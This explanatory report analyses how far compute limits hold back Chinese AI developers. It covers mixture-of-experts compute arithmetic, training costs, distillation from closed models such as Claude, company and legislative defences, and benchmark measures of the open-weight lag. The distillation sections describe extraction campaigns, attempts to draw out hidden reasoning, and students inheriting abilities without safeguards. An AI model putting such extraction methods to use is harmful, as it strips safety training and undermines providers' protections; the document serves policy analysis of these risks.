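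Imitation helps more. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But richer companies can copy too, especially when the poorer company publishes its weights. Copying also takes time, since a new training run might last three months and the copier first has to work out which ideas matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so imitation has not removed their need for compute-intensive research.

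Epoch AI thinks training on the outputs of stronger models is the only approach that favours poorer developers. It expects this to shrink a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, though it calls its evidence limited. It also expects leading companies to speed up their research by running more copies of their best models, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

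Even a permanent compute gap can amount to a fairly short delay. If the compute a capability needs falls sixfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about 15 months. That is close to the previous section's estimate that China's shortage of compute alone would put it 13 months behind.

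## How much compute does a mixture-of-experts model save?

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier, took about 3.8 × 10^25, and V3 performs better in DeepSeek's own tests. V3 has a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design and Llama 3.1 does not, which probably accounts for a factor of two or three of the elevenfold difference in compute.

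### How a router chooses experts

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, 61 of them in V3. In every layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. In a dense model such as Llama 3.1, every token passes through the whole feed-forward network, which holds most of the model's parameters. An MoE model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Despite the name, nobody assigns the experts subjects, and training determines which tokens go to each one.

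The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the procedure. The router stores a list of numbers e_i for each expert i. When a token with the list u arrives, the layer does the following:

1. It scores every expert: s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i). The dot product is larger the better the two lists match, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result to between 0 and 1.
2. It keeps the K highest scores. In V3, K is 8 and there are 256 experts to choose from.
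3. It divides each kept score by the sum of the kept scores, which gives weights g_i that add up to 1.
4. It runs the token through the chosen experts, multiplies each result by its weight, and adds these to the token's own list and to the output of one shared expert that processes every token.

Suppose a small model has four experts that score 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and K is 2. The router picks the experts that scored 0.9 and 0.6 and gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The model skips the other two for this token. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports on Ling, a Chinese model with about 300 billion parameters that uses the same mechanism with a slightly different scoring function.

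Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. DeepSeek adds a small bias to each expert's score when the router picks the top eight. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their results get.

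### Compute follows active parameters, memory follows total parameters

Each expert in V3 consists of three 7,168-by-2,048 tables of numbers, or about 44 million parameters. Of V3's 61 layers, 58 have 257 experts each, counting the shared one. The experts therefore hold about 656 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. A token uses nine experts in each of those 58 layers, or 23 billion parameters, plus the roughly 14 billion parameters outside the experts, so 37 billion are active.

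An expert that the router skips does no arithmetic for that token. The backward pass has nothing to correct in it either, because it played no part in the prediction. The usual formula for training compute therefore takes the active parameters:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using V3's total parameter count by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 operations, six times the EU's threshold. Chip time offers a rough check on the estimate based on active parameters. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, so by that estimate each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is about a third of an H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is plausible for a large cluster.

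A mixture-of-experts model doesn't save memory as it does compute, because the next token might need any of the experts and the chips have to hold all of them. V3's parameters take 671 GB at one byte each. Training took about 8,000 GB, because DeepSeek kept a precise copy of each parameter (4 bytes), the correction for it (4 bytes) and two running averages that guide the corrections (4 bytes together). That is the full memory of about 100 H800s with 80 GB each. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would use as much compute per token but need only about six chips to hold its copies, corrections and averages.

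Developers can therefore enlarge a model without adding much to its training compute. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from a South Korean government programme for national AI models. Its developers raised the number of routed experts per layer from 192 in the previous version to 256, while the active parameters stayed at 33 billion. By the arithmetic above, the extra experts add about 160 billion parameters, which need memory but almost no computation.

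### Where the elevenfold gap comes from

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP as the training budget for the 405B model. By the formula, that is enough to train on about 15.6 trillion tokens, close to V3's 14.8 trillion. Nearly the whole gap in FLOP therefore comes from the number of active parameters, 405 billion for the Llama model and 37 billion for V3.

We can learn little about MoE's saving from V3's training compute alone. A dense model with 37 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would also have taken 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but it would presumably have been weaker. The saving is the extra compute a dense model would need to match V3, and nobody has published that figure for V3 itself.

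Moonshot AI measured something close to this saving while designing Kimi K2, its model of July 2025. According to *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), a set of Chinese notes on the K2 report, the company compared models with different ratios of total to active experts. To reach the same prediction error, a model with a ratio of 48 needed 1.69 times less compute than one with a ratio of 8, 1.39 times less than one with 16, and 1.15 times less than one with 32. Each doubling of the ratio between 8 and 32 thus cut the compute by a factor of about 1.2.

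V3's ratio is 32, five doublings from a dense model's ratio of 1. If each doubling cuts compute by a factor of 1.2, MoE cut V3's compute by a factor of about 2.5. This is a crude estimate, since Moonshot's comparison did not go below 8 and the first few doublings may save more or less than the later ones. Still, the true saving would have to be more than four times this estimate for MoE to explain a factor of eleven.

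The two models also differ in other ways. DeepSeek could draw on five more months of other people's research, and it raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which probably helped on the benchmarks where V3 does best. It also trained V3 to predict two tokens ahead as well as one, and reports that this improved the results. Meta chose a plain design, and its report attributes Llama 3's gains mainly to better data and larger scale. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the inefficient models in Shah's objection to Scher's estimate.

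One of DeepSeek's best-known savings came from doing most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with 16-bit numbers. The run needs fewer chip-hours, which helps a developer who is short of chips. But the number of operations stays the same, so a FLOP threshold doesn't reflect the saving.

A factor of two or three matters less to a regulator than it may seem. It equals about one year of progress at the slowest published rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency, and MoE is itself one of the improvements behind the published rates. Developers are also already getting most of the saving. Raising the ratio from V3's 32 to 64 would save perhaps another sixth of the compute, while nearly doubling the memory the model needs.

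### Kimi K3 went back to spending more compute

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | about 15.6 trillion (implied) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
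| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | no figure | no estimate possible |

The K2 figures come from Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025). K2 is about 1.5 times as large as V3 but took slightly less compute to train. K3 has more total parameters and more active parameters than K2. The abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a router that picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, or one in 56, and claims an improvement of about 2.5 times in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2.

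That is Moonshot's own figure. In a launch post under its product brand, Kimi (2026), the company attributes the gain to the combined effect of two new ways of passing information between tokens and between layers, the larger pool of experts, and better training recipes and data. A 2.5-fold gain in the year between K2 and K3 is close to the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for pre-training, and well below the estimates for catch-up.

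Moonshot used the gain to train a larger model rather than to match K2's quality with less compute. K3 has about three times as many active parameters as K2 or V3, so each token takes about three times as much compute. If the number of tokens stayed the same, the extra compute and better methods together give K3 about eight times K2's effective compute. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary, reports that Moonshot thought open-weight developers had concentrated on post-training and left their base models at around a trillion parameters, and expected the gap to the strongest closed models to widen if that continued. DeepSeek made a smaller increase with its V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Of these, 49 billion are active, a third more than in V3.

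Nobody can work out K3's training compute from its parameters without knowing its token count. Every trillion tokens adds about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so K3 would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 16 trillion tokens and California's threshold of 10^26 after 160 trillion. If Moonshot used as much text as it did for K2, pre-training alone took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. The EU also counts reinforcement learning, and Moonshot did a lot of that. According to the same commentary, it trained nine specialised teacher models and then distilled them into one. The EU's exemption for teacher models may not apply when the developer made both the teachers and the final model. K3 could therefore be above or below the EU's threshold.

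K3 supports the case for compute thresholds better than DeepSeek-R1 did. It was the strongest open-weight model of its day, and its developer used more compute, enough to bring it at least close to the EU's threshold, though still far below the American ones.

### What the $6 million paid for

The figure of about $6 million that many people took as the cost of a strong model covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek reports that the run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, of which 2.664 million went on pre-training, 119,000 on teaching the model to handle longer documents and 5,000 on post-training. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total is $5.576 million. DeepSeek notes that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data.

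It also seems to leave out the training of a model that V3 learned from. In post-training, DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 from one of its R1 series models. The 5,000 chip-hours counted for post-training, about two and a half hours on the whole cluster, can hardly include training that model as well.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, estimate how much of that spending falls outside final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending on compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For each company, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train the models it released in a matching period, converted it into dollars using the chips' speed and a range of rental prices, and compared the result with the disclosed spending. They also included an earlier estimate for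 OpenAI.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

DeepSeek is not among the three, but if its final runs took a similar share, V3's $5.6 million would correspond to research spending on compute of $25 million to $58 million. This range is only illustrative, because the shares cover all of a company's models over a year and experiments for one model also benefit the next. It also excludes salaries. The shares are based on spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher.

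A FLOP threshold counts mainly the final run, while chip export controls also restrict the experiments, which account for most of the spending. A Chinese company that can afford V3's final run may still be unable to afford the research that made it so cheap.

But it may not have to repeat that research. DeepSeek published V3's design in detail, and the Korean A.X K2 has the same number of layers, the same expert size and the same 8 of 256 experts per token. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this kind of saving, expecting followers to spend a larger share on final runs because they can skip some of the exploration. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video models. Excluding those models lowers the share to about 12%, with a range of 6% to 24%, so the evidence is inconclusive.

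### What a developer still needs

MoE reduces the arithmetic but leaves other requirements, such as memory, unchanged or makes them worse. Holding V3 in memory during training takes about 100 H800s, not counting intermediate results, and by the same calculation a model of K3's size would take over 400. That rules out a small laboratory but not a company renting 750 H100s abroad, the most that the November 2026 rule allows without a licence. Training time would limit such a company before memory did.

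MoE also needs fast links between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly travel to the chips that hold their experts and back. Moving the data took about as long as the arithmetic. The H800's slower links made this harder, carrying 160 GB a second within a server and 50 GB a second between servers. DeepSeek responded by sending each token to at most four servers, overlapping the transfers with the calculations, and reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. Working around the slower links took some computing power and a good deal of engineering, but DeepSeek completed the run in under two months. Communication would be a bigger obstacle to training an MoE model on small clusters scattered across several sites, where the connections are much slower still.

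A finished model also needs hardware to run on. DeepSeek's service uses at least 32 chips to read users' prompts and at least 320 to write the replies. Kimi recommends 64 or more chips for K3, and Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it was short of compute. These chip counts are for serving many customers quickly, and chip controls can limit how many people a company serves.

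Somebody who downloads the weights for private use needs far less. V3 at one byte per parameter fits in the memory of nine H100s. K3's weights, at half a byte each, take up 1,400 GB, or 18 H100s, with some extra for working memory. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so V3 would fit under that limit and K3 would just exceed it. Computing speed hardly matters, because each token passes through only a small part of the model. A machine with slow chips and plenty of memory would do, and a chip limit set by computing speed would not cover it.

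## How far can distillation from closed models replace compute?

A developer that cannot afford a frontier training run can still benefit from someone else's through distillation. This means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. A closed teacher runs on its owner's machines, so producing those outputs takes none of the student developer's chips. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

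### What a student can learn from a teacher

The original technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, teaches the student to match the teacher's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose a text describes a patient's symptoms and the teacher gives flu 60%, a cold 30% and measles 10%. If p_k is the teacher's probability for token k and q_k is the student's, training reduces

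loss = −Σ p_k log q_k

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a single example can teach the student that measles is possible but unlikely.

A student can also train on the teacher's written answers. The loss is then −log q for only the word the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "flu", the example contains nothing about measles, which would appear about once in ten such answers. Conveying the same knowledge this way takes more text, but the developer needs only the text.

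The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task. It scores several attempts against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The student's developer has to generate all the attempts on its own chips.

Developers can train on a closed model's answers and grades, but not on its full probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that paid interfaces don't show enough information to match those probabilities. Developers can match them only for models whose weights they hold, which includes any open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict customers by contract from using outputs to train competing models, according to a Reuters investigation carried in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train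 home-grown rivals*.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The clearest public results come from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models on answers from DeepSeek-R1. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
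| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student keeps most of R1's ability and is far easier to run. R1 is as large as V3, so it needs about nine H100s just to hold its parameters, whereas the 32-billion-parameter student fits on one. The smallest student does respectably on MATH but poorly on GPQA, where guessing would score 25% because each question has four possible answers.

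Training the students took very little compute. Epoch AI puts the text needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. By the usual formula, a 32-billion-parameter model that reads this text once needs

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took more than 4,000 times as much compute as a distillation run that one H100 could finish in about nine days at its rated speed. Even MIRI's draft treaty, which starts monitoring training runs at 10^22 FLOP, would not cover a run that small.

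These figures exclude the resources Alibaba had already used to pre-train the Qwen models. Distillation gave the models a skill they lacked, but it relied on what they had already learned.

### How much compute distillation saves

How much compute distillation saves depends on what the developer wants the student model to do. Epoch AI calculates from the R1 results that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only several-fold on GPQA. Such a large difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability.

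Broader comparisons are scarce. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a factor of six. Judging by how fast they run, OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the larger models OpenAI distils them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that depend on remembering facts.

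Epoch AI bases its estimate of a several-fold saving in compute on this evidence, which it calls patchy. It expects larger savings for a developer who cares about a few narrow skills. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

A several-fold saving can still shorten a delay considerably. With compute needs falling sixfold a year, a tenfold gap in compute amounts to about 15 months. If distillation cuts the requirement fourfold, the remaining 2.5-fold gap takes about six months to close. China's actual lag is also roughly six months, but the match is only suggestive, because fourfold is one reading of "several" and the sixfold yearly rate may already include some gains from distillation.

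### What Chinese developers are accused of

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs without permission, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Later disclosures added Alibaba to the accused and reported much larger numbers. The think tank SCSP gives the June figure for Alibaba in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, and Exame gives the September figures in *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

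| Anthropic's disclosure | Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | not given | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
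| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12 million |

SCSP cautions that these are the company's own counts, which nobody has independently verified. The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the figures may count some exchanges twice. The counts also include more than training data. According to Exame, Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their models' work.

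The alleged uses were mostly coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against criteria, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning. In Interconnects, Lambert doubts that these grades went directly into a large training run, and thinks 150,000 exchanges are too few to matter much for DeepSeek's next model.

Lambert takes the Moonshot and MiniMax figures more seriously. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they total 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data. But 400 billion tokens is less than 3% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

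Buying that much text would also be cheap by the industry's standards. Anthropic's Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, so 100 billion tokens would cost $5 million at the list price, compared with $141 million for MiniMax's research compute in a year.

### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

The strongest official accusation of distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says distillation is the core of their development strategy, not just a supplement, and has led to much shorter development times and lower costs.

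The advisory's main evidence is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That shows how much effort the companies put into distillation, but not how much worse their models would be without it. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the teacher models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but then the list is weak evidence about how DeepSeek built the originals.

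The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the government's order kept it offline from 12 to 30 June, and Moonshot released K3 in July. Pre-training takes weeks or months, so Fable's answers can hardly have contributed to that stage of K3's training, but they could have improved its post-training. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced K3's gains and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture.

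Lambert disagrees with the advisory, arguing that the best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The teacher's attempts can't replace the student's, because the method adjusts how likely the student is to repeat what it did itself. The developer therefore needs its own chips, and Lambert says that generating the attempts takes up most of the compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became strong at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's worked solutions.

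Worked solutions make reinforcement learning easier to start, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. But they don't have to come from closed models. American developers pay experts to write them, and a Chinese developer could do the same at greater expense.

Lambert was responding to the February disclosure. By September, Anthropic was alleging nearly 200 million exchanges, about twelve times as many as in February. At Lambert's rate of tokens per exchange, that would be 2 to 5 trillion tokens, although a lot of them may be text that users sent to Claude rather than text Claude wrote. So the evidence for a large effect is stronger than when Lambert called distillation less than crucial, even though the argument about reinforcement learning still holds.

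People close to the matter also disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap between US and Chinese AI. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Fedasiuk (2026) comes closer to the second view in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

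Chinese officials defend distillation as standard practice. According to The Straits Times, they told American officials in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Most of the examples it describes are modest. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for instance, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

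American developers also distil models, both their own and Chinese open-weight ones. The dispute is mainly about distilling covertly and against the provider's terms.

### What happened when access got harder

Late 2026 provides a rough test, because American companies had tightened their safeguards against distillation by then. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites people familiar with two of the companies. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it fell behind schedule partly because the safeguards were working better. Moonshot also slowed down, and it has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use.

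It seems that losing compute could cause longer delays. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas chips, and one source expects its next flagship model, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027. The new chip rule could push the release of GLM-5.5 into 2027.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, explains in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation affect post-training, so they should slow the intermediate releases that improve an existing model. He says limits on compute affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Z.AI's recent releases fit his point about compute. While GLM-5.5 was late, the company released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

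This evidence comes from a few anonymous sources, and the chip rule took effect while the safeguards were still having an effect, so the two are hard to separate. It does suggest that distillation had been saving these companies time, but that they could not use it to replace a large training run.

### What a public release passes on

Anthropic argues that critics are wrong to take China's rapid progress as proof that chip controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. It adds that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also limits distillation.

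The second claim is only partly convincing. Reinforcement learning on the student model needs many chips, but the models distilled from R1 took very little compute to train, and the teacher's owner supplies the chips that generate the answers. Lambert thinks paid access to models is one of the few ways a company short of chips can effectively get more compute. The United States can therefore refuse to sell a Chinese company an H200 while an American developer sells that company the output of a much larger cluster.

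The timing of releases matters as much as the supply of chips. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Each public release gives competitors a better model to distill, and if a competitor publishes the distilled model's weights, anyone can download part of the capability that the original developer used its compute to produce. Chip controls delay this only to the extent that training the distilled model still requires chips.

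Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, warns that a distilled model may inherit a strong model's abilities without its safeguards. The distilled model learns to refuse a request only if its training includes refusals, and its developer decides whether to include them.

A teacher's refusals limit what it passes on. If Claude declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, its answers contain no such explanation to train on. General skill at reasoning or programming passes on more easily, and attackers can use it for other purposes. Students also seem to learn reasoning better than rare facts, judging by the GPQA results and the mini models' poor recall. That would make distillation a greater concern for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. But the R1 results cover only mathematics and science questions, so a regulator would have to test the student itself to confirm this.

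### How companies try to prevent it

Anthropic looks for request patterns that suggest distillation, shares warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers, and checks some types of accounts more strictly. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The US agencies' advisory recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would then get worse answers without knowing it.

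Companies also hide their models' reasoning. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, and this text is valuable for training because it shows each step. OpenAI does not show the full working by default, and Google began hiding Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Anthropic now shows only a summary by default. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes "preserved thinking", a feature Anthropic introduced in October 2026 that stops users from changing a conversation's history to draw the reasoning out.

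A company can hide its model's reasoning, but it still has to show customers the finished answers. It can't block requests for full explanations without losing much of what it sells, because maths students have as much reason as competitors to ask for them. Fedasiuk considers a ban on distillation unenforceable because any customer can turn answers into training data. Lambert expects distillation to be far harder to restrict than chip shipments. One company's safeguards also achieve little while another sells access to a comparable model to distill from, as when Moonshot moved to Google's and Meta's models.

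Developers could keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers. This would work much better but would cost them sales, and Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling access through an interface. No American rule requires developers to restrict access this way. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

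### Laws and sanctions

In April 2026, Congress began work on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, which aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The government could also put them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031.

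Supporters see the bill as an extension of chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says it closes a loophole that lets China distil American models instead of training its own. The Center for Data Innovation agrees that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak, but wants changes so that the bill does not discourage legitimate research. In June, the bill's sponsor drafted an amendment that distinguishes a legitimate research method from "model extraction attacks" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This distinction will be difficult to apply because the two can produce identical training data.

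The administration has threatened sanctions without waiting for the bill. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. According to Zhou, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for distillation as of October.

Sanctions could deter future distillation campaigns, but they can't undo a finished one. Moonshot has already published K3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware to run the model can read its full output probabilities and train a student model to match them, without buying access from Anthropic or anyone else.

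## Does the gap between closed and open models show that the controls work?

Chip export controls are meant to keep Chinese developers behind, but even an exact measure of the gap between closed and open models would not show how much of it the controls caused. Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones, and much of that range comes from the choice of test.

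### How Epoch AI computes the lag

Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. To measure how far open-weight models lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the one with the highest score so far and finds the last day when the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that day. It averaged four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The average gap in score was 8 points, up from about 7 in Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models*.

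Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that score on 18 November 2025. If catching up with a closed model means beating its score, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, so without one it would have passed six months by 28 May.

Epoch AI's main figure uses a more lenient rule because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. Under the strict rule, the average gap for 2026 is six months instead of four. That two-month difference is twice the reported change since 2025.

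Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. In this comparison, it counts two models as equal if their scores are within one point of each other. The longest lag was for GPT-4, which Chinese developers matched in May 2024. The Chinese lag differs from the open-weight lag even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. This is partly because the two estimates use different matching rules, and partly because Western companies such as Meta published the best open models until mid-2024.

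### One model, six lags

Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time, and several groups compared it with American models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, some suited to a data analyst and others to a security expert with over ten years' experience. It also had the model attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

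*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covered more domains. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Source | What it measured | Comparable American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
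| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

AISI treats the network attack as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such simulations. It puts the overall gap at four to seven months, which is smaller than the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

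Z.AI's own estimate of the gap is the smallest, and CAISI's private tests cast doubt on it. In one of them, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Developers can train on public benchmarks or very similar problems, but they can't do that with a test they have never seen.

CAISI found a larger discrepancy for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

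p = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

Here θ_i is the model's ability, δ_j is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same sigmoid function that V3's router uses. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, then finds when American models had the same ability as the Chinese model. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The estimated gap was about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but 44% on PortBench, compared with GPT-5.5's 78%.

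*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measures how much later the first open model reached a series of score thresholds than the first closed model did. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Some of the difference between public and private benchmarks may be spurious, because people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and a faulty setup can lower the scores.

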